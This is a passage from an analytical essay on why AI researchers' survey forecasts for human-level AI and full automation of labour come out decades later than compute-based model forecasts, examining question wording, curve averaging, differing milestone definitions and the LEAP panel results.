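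Respondents may also have read FAOL as the point at which employers have actually replaced their workers. The wording of both questions rules this out, but Grace and colleagues consider the mistake possible, given what they saw when testing the questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a specialist report on forecasting methods, makes the same mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher hurrying through a fifteen-minute survey could also misread the definition.

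The dates for individual jobs are evidence against this being the main cause. Those questions used the same definition of "automatable", so respondents who had adoption in mind should have applied it there too. Replacing the world's lorry fleets would take many years even after a machine could drive them, yet in 2016 researchers expected truck driving to be automatable in about eleven years. And if only a fifth of the FAOL group had adoption in mind, each of them would have to add several centuries to shift the average date by 69 years. The averaged curve is calculated differently, but a minority can lower it only by a limited amount.

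Grace and colleagues also mention the possibility that people picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. If so, the two groups had different achievements in mind, and some of the 69-year gap would reflect what they actually believe about robots.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The survey also varies whether respondents give years or probabilities. Some get the fixed-probabilities form and name a year for each probability, while others get the fixed-years form and give a probability for each year. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 in one form should do the same in the other.

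Since 2016, Grace and colleagues have found that researchers' forecasts differ with the wording of the question. They randomly assign half the respondents to name the year by which an event reaches a given probability, and the other half to name its probability by a given year. Each respondent keeps the same form throughout. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 among people who named years, and by 2057 among people who named probabilities.

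AI Impacts reviewed about twenty surveys on human-level AI and also found that fixed-probabilities questions tend to produce earlier dates. The effect appears for narrower and more familiar events too. In Adamczewski's example of retail sales, the typical person who gave probabilities put the chance of automation by 2043 at 50%. Among those who named years, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

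Adamczewski also publishes the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging. The table gives the median answer to each question in 2023, with times measured from the survey.

| Event | Form of question | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed-probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| HLMI | Fixed-years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| FAOL | Fixed-probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years, 90% in 100 years |
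| FAOL | Fixed-years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely answered 20. Those who were asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years answered 30%, and they did not reach 50% until 40 years. The two groups also differed by a factor of two on when HLMI would become 10% likely, with the first group giving 5 years and the second giving 10.

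The FAOL answers are harder to compare, and they disagree less than they first appear to. People who named years put 50% at 70 years, while the other group put 10% at 50 years. A single curve could pass through both points if it rose steeply between them. But the people who named years also put 10% at 40 years, so they would presumably have given something like 20% for 50 years, about twice what the other group gave.

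The table also lets readers compare tasks with jobs while holding everything else constant. When the question specified 20 years, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance and FAOL a 2% chance. When the question specified a 50% chance, the typical answers were 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. That 50-year gap is smaller than the published 69 years, but it doesn't depend on any curve or average.

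Nobody has established why the two forms give such different results. One plausible reason is that respondents take the numbers in a question as a hint about the answer. Somebody who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may assume that the probability should climb over that range. Another plausible reason is that the fixed-years form makes scepticism easy to express. A doubter can type 0%, as at least 15% of the fixed-years group did for FAOL within 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities form, the same doubter has to either invent a number of years or type "never", which hardly anyone does.

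There is no agreed way to decide which form of the question to believe. In 2016, Grace and colleagues looked for guidance in the forecasting literature, found no clear answer, and gave the two forms equal weight, as later rounds do. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the dates from groups of researchers whose answers are 17 years apart.

The gap between the survey and the models depends heavily on which wording is used. The survey's date for HLMI is 2040 with fixed probabilities and 2057 with fixed years. Epoch AI's median of 2029 is 11 years earlier than the first date and 28 years earlier than the second. Cotra's 2022 estimate of 2040 matches the first and is 17 years earlier than the second. The AI Futures Project's forecasters state their own judgements as dates for set probabilities, so the fixed-probabilities date is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs.

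In 2023, the form of the question made a bigger difference than where respondents came from, although people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016, where respondents came from mattered more. A regression on that year's answers suggests that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the expected wait by a little under 30%, while researchers from North America gave waits nearly three times as long as those from Asia.

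### From the answers to a single date

Analysts have to make choices of their own to turn survey answers into a date, and Adamczewski's reanalysis tests several of them. They need to fit curves to the answers partly because the fixed-years question goes up to 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. This discrepancy was a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable. Without curves, analysts couldn't combine the HLMI and FAOL answers, or combine answers from people who gave years with answers from people who gave probabilities.

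More than 15% of the curves fitted to individual respondents' answers fit extremely poorly, though correcting them barely changes the combined result. The usual method minimises the squared error in probability, so an error from 50% to 55% counts the same as one from 90% to 95%. As a result, when a curve cannot pass through all three of a person's points, it sometimes fits two of them but not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

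Curve fitting also matters more for FAOL because half the group gave no probabilities for years after 2073. Their average probability for 2073 was about 25%. The 50% date of 2116 is 43 years later, so for these people it depends on how a fitted curve continues past their last answer. Small differences in processing could easily shift that date. Adamczewski's table puts the FAOL median at 2110 instead of the published 2116, although it lists the same type of curve and the same averaging. The HLMI median is 2047 in both the table and the published results.

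Choosing how to combine the curves is harder. Averaging the years that people name doesn't work, because a few answers of "never" swamp the rest. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is 784,000 years. "Never" is entered as 100 million years, so about three such answers are enough to produce that figure.

Grace and colleagues avoid this by averaging probabilities at each year, but that average barely reflects how extreme an answer is. Averaging 1% with 10% gives 5.5%, and averaging 0.1% with 10% gives 5.05%, even though the first forecaster in the second pair is ten times as doubtful. The geometric mean of odds, which some statisticians recommend instead, gives 3.2% and 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply it directly because many respondents give probabilities of 0% or 100%, which override everyone else's answers. When he capped the extreme answers, he found that the ordinary average behaves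 roughly as though nobody had gone below 10% or above 90%, which makes it a poor fit for a survey that specifically asks for the 10% and 90% points.

For FAOL, the average and median of the curves differ because respondents are so divided. For 2080 and 2100, their probabilities cluster near zero and near 100%, and the average falls in between, where there are few answers. So a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116 reflects a split between people who are nearly sure it will have happened by then and people who are nearly sure it won't have. Forecasts for HLMI are less skewed and don't split this way.

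The averaging also affects the early end of the HLMI curve, where surveys and models nearly agree. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027, but the typical respondent reached 10% in 2028 in one form of the question and 2033 in the other. The averaged date is earlier because a minority of respondents have very short timelines.

Adamczewski's most contentious step is to treat HLMI and FAOL as one question. He gives the two sets of answers equal weight, takes the median curve, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled median is 26 years later than the published HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the published FAOL date. It is still 44 years later than Epoch AI's 2029.

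Pooling is a mistake if one wording brings out researchers' considered opinion and the other confuses them. It would then be better to discard the confusing one, because a date halfway between the two describes nobody's view. Adamczewski replies that the published figures already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two, and hardly anyone objects. He also concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable". That seems too strong for HLMI, since three ways of asking gave waits of 17, 19 and 34 years, but it may be about right for FAOL.

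He wants a single figure because readers choose one anyway. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave HLMI alone and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but the imbalance suggests that researchers are known for expecting advanced AI around the middle of the century partly because writers tend to repeat the HLMI date. If writers had chosen the FAOL date instead, the same respondents would look like firm sceptics.

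### Whether the effect cancels out over time

AI Impacts argues that its survey can show how forecasts are changing even if the dates themselves are inaccurate, because it asks almost identical questions each time. When it released the 2023 results, AI Impacts noted that the expected wait had fallen for both HLMI and FAOL.

The fall does not depend on mixing the two forms of the question. Among fixed-probabilities respondents alone, the HLMI date moved about 12 years earlier (95% confidence interval 8 to 17) and the FAOL date about 38 years earlier (13 to 62). In 2023, even the form that produced the later HLMI date gave 34 years, less than Grace and colleagues' combined figure of 37 years for 2022.

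The published median dates moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, but the waits shrank by nearly equal proportions. The wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. Similar proportions would be expected if wording multiplies the answer by some factor and the news of 2023 shortened everybody's underlying estimate by about a third.

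The factor has grown over time. The predicted wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. So the survey offers no fixed correction for turning researchers' answers into a true date, though it is good evidence that they shortened their timelines in 2023.

The thermometer defence also only helps with tracking changes in forecasts, whereas comparing a survey with a model requires accurate dates. Grace and colleagues write that if apparently unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, then even the combined answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. They cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had seen examples of low-probability events. AI researchers are more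 used to numbers, which probably makes them less suggestible.

### Models depend on choices too

Defenders of the survey can reply that models' dates are no more stable. Grace and colleagues list median dates from a 2023 review of forecasting models. The earliest is 2052, from biological anchors. A model of whole brain emulation gives 2064, two others give dates later than 2100, and one based on the rate of new insights gives a date later than 3000. That range is far wider than the range between the survey's wordings. Most of these models do not base their dates on compute, but the dates from compute-based models also shift a lot when their builders change an input. Changing one parameter shifted the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder by 21 years.

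This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a model's date as a measurement, but it is a weaker defence of the survey. When a modeller changes the assumed growth rate of compute, the date changes for a stated reason that critics can check against data and dispute. The change may show that the growth rate matters. When researchers move from 20 years to 40 because a questionnaire supplied the years, the change comes from a logically irrelevant detail, which is a sign that at least one of the answers is wrong.

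### How many years wording can explain

Wording probably explains most of the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL. The answers about what follows HLMI suggest that at least about 30 of those years do not reflect a consistent belief about jobs. If the two questions describe the same event, wording could explain all 69. In 2023, the FAOL date was 87 years later than Epoch AI's date, so asking about occupations could account for between a third and four-fifths of that gap.

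The 18-year gap between HLMI and Epoch AI's date is much harder to explain by question wording. Using only the fixed-probabilities answers still leaves researchers 11 years later than the model, and using only the fixed-years answers widens the gap to 28 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so wording makes the size of the gap uncertain but gives no reason to think 18 years is too large.

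## The case that the two sides are dating different events

The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and Epoch AI's date for transformative AI are 18 years apart, but they might be compatible. HLMI covers every task, including surgery and plumbing, while most compute modellers give dates only for what software can do. Both dates would be right if AI could do all office work by 2029 but robots could not do all physical work until 2047.

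The difference in events can explain the gap only if the researchers who give 2047 for HLMI also expect the modellers' easier events around 2030. Their answers about individual jobs are one test of this, and a 2026 survey about AI that does no physical work is a stronger test.

### What each modeller is dating

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that could raise the growth rate of the world economy tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. The growth rate rose by about the same factor over the Industrial Revolution. One example is a program that can do nearly everything a skilled professional can do from a computer with an internet connection. Cotra forecasts when somebody will be able to afford to train such software. The transformation itself would come later, because it depends on people adopting the technology, as Convergence Analysis'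 *Timelines to Transformative AI* points out.

In a 2023 Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, Tom Davidson estimates when AI could readily perform every cognitive task. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to give the task to AI and could make the necessary changes within about a year. He also estimates when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value.

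The AI Futures Project's model has a series of milestones, none of which requires a robot. A company with the first, an Automated Coder, might still need people to decide which experiments to run, but it no longer needs them once it has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Lifland and colleagues describe as able to automate all white-collar work.

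### How the definitions differ

| Event | Kind of work | How much of it | Cost | What counts as arrival | AI speeds up the research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's transformative AI | Mostly computer work | Enough to speed up growth tenfold | Profitable to use | Somebody can afford to train it | No |
| Davidson's milestone | Cognitive | Every task | Profitable to use | Organisations could adopt it within a year | Yes |
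| Automated Coder | Coding | The whole job | Implied by the company's choice | A company would give up its programmers to keep it | Yes |
| SAR | AI research | The whole job | Implied by the company's choice | A company would prefer it to human researchers | Yes |
| TED-AI | Cognitive | Virtually every task | Not specified | It exists | Yes |
| HLMI | Cognitive and physical | Every task | Cheaper than people | It is feasible | Not specified |
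| FAOL | Cognitive and physical | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Suitable machines could be built | Not specified |

HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the most demanding events in the table, so they should come last. How much later depends on which differences between the events matter.

Cost probably explains little of the difference in dates. If an AI system could do a job but cost ten times as much as the person doing it now, and its running cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would undercut the person in a little over two years. Adoption should matter even less, because both the surveys and the models exclude it.

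Surveys with easier milestones than HLMI have mostly not produced earlier dates, even though AI could in principle do "virtually every" task decades before it can do the last one and reach HLMI. Convergence Analysis cites a 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid for. The combined forecast was 2068. Zhang and colleagues required at least 90% of economically relevant tasks and got 2060, the same year that AI Impacts got for every task in its 2022 survey.

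One older survey asked about an easier milestone and got an earlier date. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most professions as well as a typical person, and the combined forecast was 2040. But their respondents included people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence, who may have been unusually optimistic.

That leaves physical work and the speed of research. The HLMI question doesn't mention AI doing research, so a respondent could easily picture research continuing at its usual pace. The AI Futures Project and Davidson assume that AI takes over more and more of the research, which affects how soon later milestones arrive.

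### From automated research to every task

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think AI will probably go from automating its own research to automating all white-collar work in about a year or less. Davidson's forecast is slower and covers a wider range of capability, from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He gave even odds that this would take under three years, and roughly a one in five chance that it would take more than ten.

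These forecasters expect short lags because of a feedback loop. Once AI can do AI research, a very large and fast automated workforce can research the remaining problems in law or accountancy. Each improvement in AI also improves that workforce. Progress that would have taken human researchers ten years might then take one.

HLMI also requires machines that work in the physical world, where a faster researcher may still have to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAR and HLMI are ten years of ordinary progress apart. Six of those years go to work on computers, such as designing better algorithms and training robots in simulation, and four go to building robots and testing them in kitchens and operating theatres. If automated researchers do the computer work ten times as fast but cannot speed up the physical work, the lag is 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. If they do it a hundred times as fast,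 the lag is still just over 4 years. Someone who thinks the physical work needs twelve years will expect a lag of more than twelve years, however clever the researchers are.

Because HLMI is about feasibility, people who expect a short lag can point out that one robot that operates better than surgeons would be enough. But the robot also has to be cheaper than a surgeon, which may require mass production. And if it learns partly by operating on patients, its developers can collect that experience only as fast as hospitals allow.

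There are few forecasts of how long the physical part will take. In late 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032 (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*). That is about five years after Lifland and colleagues' date for SAR. A robot surgeon would be much harder to build than a household robot, but the forecast also doesn't assume that superhuman researchers will be helping from 2027.

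A lag of two to five years from SAR to HLMI therefore seems reasonable for somebody who accepts the feedback loop, and ten to fifteen years for somebody who expects robotics and testing to be slow. The shorter lag would account for at most a quarter of the 20 years between SAR in 2027 and HLMI in 2047, and the longer one for at least half.

The researchers in AI Impacts' survey seem closer to the slow view. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty years. The median chance given for AI being vastly better than people at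 every profession within two years of HLMI was 10%. Machines can already do all the research at HLMI, so the same people are unlikely to expect a faster change after SAR.

But a long lag explains the survey's date only if researchers also expect the modellers' milestones to arrive early.

### What researchers expect for single jobs

Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks and four occupations as well as HLMI and FAOL. The table gives the year the combined 2023 forecast reached 50% for some of the later milestones. The dates for occupations are approximate and are based on where they fall in the study's ordering of all the milestones.

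| Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 2033–2035 |
| Truck driver | about 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 2042 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2045 |
| HLMI | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 2050 |
| Surgeon | after 2050 |
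| AI researcher | after surgeon |
| FAOL | 2116 |

The survey respondents put AI research last among the four occupations, later even than surgery, which is almost the reverse of the order the AI Futures Project expects. In its model, AI research is one of the first jobs to be automated, and this makes the automation of other jobs happen sooner. The "AI researcher" question is also close to the definition of SAR, since both are about machines that do the whole job better than people. Comparing SAR with the "AI researcher" date instead of with HLMI increases the gap from 20 years to more than 23.

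Some of this may come from how AI Impacts asks about occupations, which seems to produce late dates for jobs that respondents find hard to imagine automating. Respondents may have found the job of AI researcher especially awkward to think about. Among those asked to name years, about 10% of those who saw the question about AI researchers left it blank, the highest rate for any question in the survey. Questions about tasks avoid this problem and produce earlier dates. Researchers expected AI to be able to do a study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference by 2042. A system that could do this would arguably still fall short of SAR, yet 2042 is 15 years later than 2027.

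The dates for the other jobs are less surprising. Those for drivers and shop workers are about twelve years before HLMI, although respondents disagreed widely. In Adamczewski's breakdown of the retail answers, the middle half of those asked about 2043 gave probabilities from 30% to 90%. The 2016 respondents gave 2053 for surgeons, and Grace and colleagues report that the date has since moved later. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) charts the probabilities that the 2022 respondents gave for full automation within 50 years, which were 90% for truck driving, 80% for retail sales and about 50% for surgery. Its text appears to treat these probabilities as the share of jobs that machines will take.

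The dates are also evidence against the idea that physical work explains the late forecast for HLMI. Respondents expected surgery to be automated late, but they expected machines to drive trucks and wire houses before HLMI. They gave even odds that machines would be able to fold laundry and assemble any LEGO set within ten years. Most of the tasks with the latest dates, such as proving new theorems, involve no physical work. If respondents had left physical work out of HLMI, the hardest remaining tasks would have been mathematics and research, and their forecast for HLMI might hardly have changed.

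One comparison favours the different-events explanation. The same researchers thought that by 2028 AI would probably be able to build a website that handles payments. That date is close to several of the modellers' dates for an Automated Coder, but the researchers expected HLMI to take another two decades. Building one website is much easier than replacing a company's programmers, so this is only weak evidence that the two sides agree about coding. But it suggests that they might disagree about how quickly everything else follows.

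### An AGI that does no physical work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. Its panelists include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does only non-physical work.

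Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.

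This is easier than HLMI because it involves no robots, AI can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and the system can cost more than a person. It is harder in one respect, because AI has to beat a very good professional. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition, under which AI outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Both versions are close to TED-AI. If physical work and the last few hard tasks in each occupation were making expert dates late, the experts on this panel should have given dates much nearer to the modellers'.

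The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

The median of 2050 makes the experts look more confident than they are, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including that chance means multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8, which lowers the probability by 2050 from 50% to 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%.

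Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives a date of about 2057. The curve probably reaches 62.5% slightly earlier, because it flattens as it rises, taking 11 years to go from 25% to 50% and 15 years to go from 50% to 75%. The mid-to-late 2050s is a fair estimate, though it combines the median answers to two questions and might not match any particular expert's view.

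So LEAP's experts dated an event that should come before HLMI about ten years later than the 2023 survey dated HLMI, even though they had seen more than two further years of rapid progress. This doesn't mean that AI researchers have moved their dates later, because the panels are different and LEAP's includes economists and policy researchers who don't publish at AI conferences. Asking the same people about both events would be a cleaner test. But the result is the opposite of what the different-events explanation predicts, and it leaves a gap of nearly thirty years between the dates for TED-AI and LEAP's AGI, which are quite similar milestones.

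Timing accounts for a little of this. The experts answered about half a year before METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But in April, even the later of the AI Futures Project's two medians for an Automated Coder was mid-2030. If TED-AI followed five years later, it would arrive around 2035, still about two decades before the experts' date.

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks fairly reliably by 2030, but both groups doubted that other white-collar work would follow soon. Lifland and colleagues think it will take about a year to get from automated AI research to automated office work, while LEAP's experts seem to expect decades between long coding tasks and AGI. The milestones are different, but the two sides also disagree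 about how far apart they are.

### Whether the panel's agreement is a fair test

LEAP's panelists were forecasting when a majority of them would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it is first built. People already disagree about what current systems can do. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote LEAP's first report, mentions in a reply to Bouchard that some panelists thought the institute's "slow progress" scenario for 2030 had already come true in 2025. Others found that view baffling. If experts disagree about AGI in the same way, a majority could take years to accept it. The system also has to be on sale, so a company's best AI would not count if the company used it only for its own research.

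The institute asks in this way because it needs some means of settling the answer, and nobody has the authority to declare that AGI exists. Murphy explains that using the panel's own later judgement lets the institute reward accurate forecasts.

An earlier LEAP question had a more serious flaw. In 2025 the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. It then reported the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano erupted between now and then. The true share will be close to either 0% or 100%. Somebody who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, so the answer doesn't show how likely they think an eruption is. The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but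 important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids this error because panelists give the probability that a majority will agree, so one who thinks agreement is 51% likely can answer 51%. The forecast date could still be later than AGI's arrival, because most panelists may take time to accept that it has arrived. But the definition is fairly concrete, and a system that outperformed most lawyers, accountants and programmers would be hard to dismiss for long. A five-year delay would put AGI itself in the early 2050s. For the forecast to imply AGI near 2030, the experts would have to expect most of their colleagues to deny for more than twenty years that AGI existed.

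An earlier forecasting tournament used a different judge and got a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe AGI existed by certain dates. According to Convergence Analysis, the median expert on AI gave 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 87% by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 40% for 2050 and 80% for 2100. The forecasts are similar even though one philosopher and a large panel might take very different amounts of time to recognise AGI, so the choice of judge doesn't seem to have much effect.

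The year 2100 in the question may matter more. It may have led panelists to spread their probabilities over the rest of the century, just as AI Impacts' respondents seem to take hints from the years in its questions. The institute could check this by asking some panelists about 2050 instead. In AI Impacts' survey, changing the form of the question moved the HLMI date by 17 years. A shift that large would put the LEAP date around 2040, still more than ten years after TED-AI.

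### Dating AI by its effects

Compute modellers who date transformative AI are forecasting AI's potential impact, and AI might transform society without being able to do every job. One LEAP question comes closer to measuring this impact, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On that scale, electricity is an example of level 8, a "technology of the century", and agriculture of level 9, a "technology of the millennium". Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI by comparison with the industrial and agricultural revolutions, so level 9 is a reasonable match.

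On average, LEAP's experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10, on par with the rise of humans. That makes a 35% chance of level 9 or 10 by 2040, whereas their overall probability of AGI doesn't reach 35% until about 2047. Asking about impact therefore moves the experts' 35% date about seven years earlier, fairly close to that of Cotra's 2022 forecast for transformative AI, which reached 35% in 2036.

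Part of the seven-year difference comes from comparing an average with a median. In AI Impacts' survey, the average probabilities for HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years were about five to eight percentage points higher than the medians. Subtracting seven points from LEAP's 35% reduces the difference to three or four years. If both groups dated the same kind of event, the gap of nearly thirty years between these experts and the modellers would therefore shrink by three to seven years.

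## The case that surveyed researchers have not weighed the compute argument

AI researchers may give later dates than compute modellers because they have spent less time on the question. A modeller can spend months projecting hardware prices and the size of training runs, while a survey respondent has minutes and may never have worked out when somebody will be able to afford enough compute to train advanced AI. If this explanation is right, researchers have overlooked the compute argument rather than rejected it, and considering it would move their dates towards the models' dates.

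### Building AI and forecasting it

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that building AI and forecasting it are different activities. He compared relying only on AI researchers for dates to relying on solar-power developers, or oil companies, to forecast climate change, since such companies know only part of what a forecaster needs. The reports behind his estimate drew on neuroscience, curve-fitting, growth economics and the philosophy of probability as well as AI, and no job or credential covers all of these. He thought predicting when advanced AI will arrive was more like predicting an election or trading in a financial market than like academic research.

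Studies of other fields partly support him. Grace and colleagues acknowledge a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. They reply that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been much more regular than politics, and that the average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than one person's.

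*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also objects to treating AI researchers as having special knowledge of the future. But it cites work in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it, while those one step removed are more confident. If so, the modellers, rather than the surveyed researchers, may be missing something. The least certain number in a compute model is the amount of compute that advanced AI requires, and people who train neural networks may be well placed to see how far current methods fall short.

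Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to give researchers' dates less weight, but it doesn't imply that the dates are too late, because poor forecasters can err in either direction. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel dated AGI only three years earlier than its experts did, so forecasting skill alone does not seem to bring someone's date close to 2030.

### Signs of little thought

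Karnofsky also complained that researchers were not thinking hard about dates, and the 2023 survey, which took about a quarter of an hour, gave them little time to do so. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on a probability curve for each of four tasks, then three more for HLMI or eighteen more for the series of questions about occupations. They also asked about safety and social consequences, so few respondents can have spent more than a minute or two on HLMI.

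Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts illustrates this answer with the words "This has been a particular interest of mine".

Some of the answers look careless. In 2023, 196 people, about 7% of respondents, gave probabilities that fell over time. For example, they might have given a milestone a higher chance of happening by 2033 than by 2043, even though anything that happens by 2033 has also happened by 2043. The large effects of wording also suggest that many respondents had no settled view. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median chance within 20 years was 10% for machines doing every task but 0.01% for machines doing every job.

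Researchers also seem not to know how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% thought they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% thought they differed a lot. Yet their estimates varied enormously, and people who often discussed the question with colleagues would probably have noticed.

But these signs can make the dates seem less considered than they were. In 2016, 8% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI, and another 31% said "a lot", which AI Impacts illustrates as having thought enough to have one's own views. Another 28% reported a moderate amount of thought, and only 33% little or very little. So about two in five researchers claimed to have a considered opinion, and someone who has held an opinion for years can write it down in a minute. Those opinions may have had nothing to do with compute, though,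 since the survey has no question about what people base their dates on.

### The sudden change after ChatGPT

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, which is stronger evidence that researchers weren't basing their forecasts on compute. The two surveys are comparable because, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were identical and both sampled authors from the same two conferences. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data, it increased more than a million-fold between the two surveys. Cotra, by contrast, made her own date ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022.

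The researchers' date then moved 13 years earlier over the 14 months that included ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had made ChatGPT by further training an existing language model to hold conversations, so people could learn little from its release about hardware prices or the size of training runs. But ChatGPT was the first machine many people had seen answer almost any question in fluent prose.

If researchers changed their forecasts because of products they had seen, their dates should have moved most for the things chatbots had visibly become better at. The table shows how much earlier the average 50% date was in 2023 than in 2022. It uses a comparison by Grace and colleagues of respondents who gave years for set probabilities, and it leaves out the most extreme answers.

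| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher (the whole job) | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Surgeon (the whole job) | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Beat the fastest runners in a city race, as a robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
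| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Truck driver (the whole job) | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |

The pattern roughly fits. Dates for writing and for open-ended questions moved by five or six years, while those for laundry, trucks and LEGO hardly moved. Surgery and the robot race don't fit, but both results are only just statistically significant. With 39 comparisons, about two should be significant by chance.

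The date for HLMI also moved much further than the dates for most single tasks. The dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds shifted by one year on average, and 11 moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had little room to move. But they put theorem-proving, which HLMI requires, about two decades away, and that date did not change. The shift in the HLMI date looks more like a change in researchers' general impression of AI than a reassessment of what was still missing.

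This history can be read in other ways. A researcher who correctly projected compute growth in 2016 would have had no reason to change their date by 2022, so a steady date can be a sign of good foresight. Products are also evidence about how much compute advanced AI requires. GPT-4 showed what a training run of its size could achieve, and a modeller should respond to that, as Kokotajlo did when Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

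ChatGPT's popularity affected the supply of compute by giving investors a reason to pay for larger training runs. A researcher using a compute model could have changed their forecast date for advanced AI for that reason alone.

There is little evidence on whether the events of 2023, which included two widely signed public letters about AI's dangers, led researchers to think about the subject properly for the first time, but what there is suggests they did not. The share who had given the timing of HLMI a great deal of thought was 7.6% in 2023, almost the same as in 2016.

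### How much credit researchers give to compute

Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked some survey respondents what drives progress in AI. Respondents imagine that the field had only half as much of something, such as funding, over the past decade, and estimate how much less progress there would have been. For hardware, AI Impacts told respondents in 2016 that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and asked them to imagine that it had fallen by a factor of only 5, about half as far in orders of magnitude.

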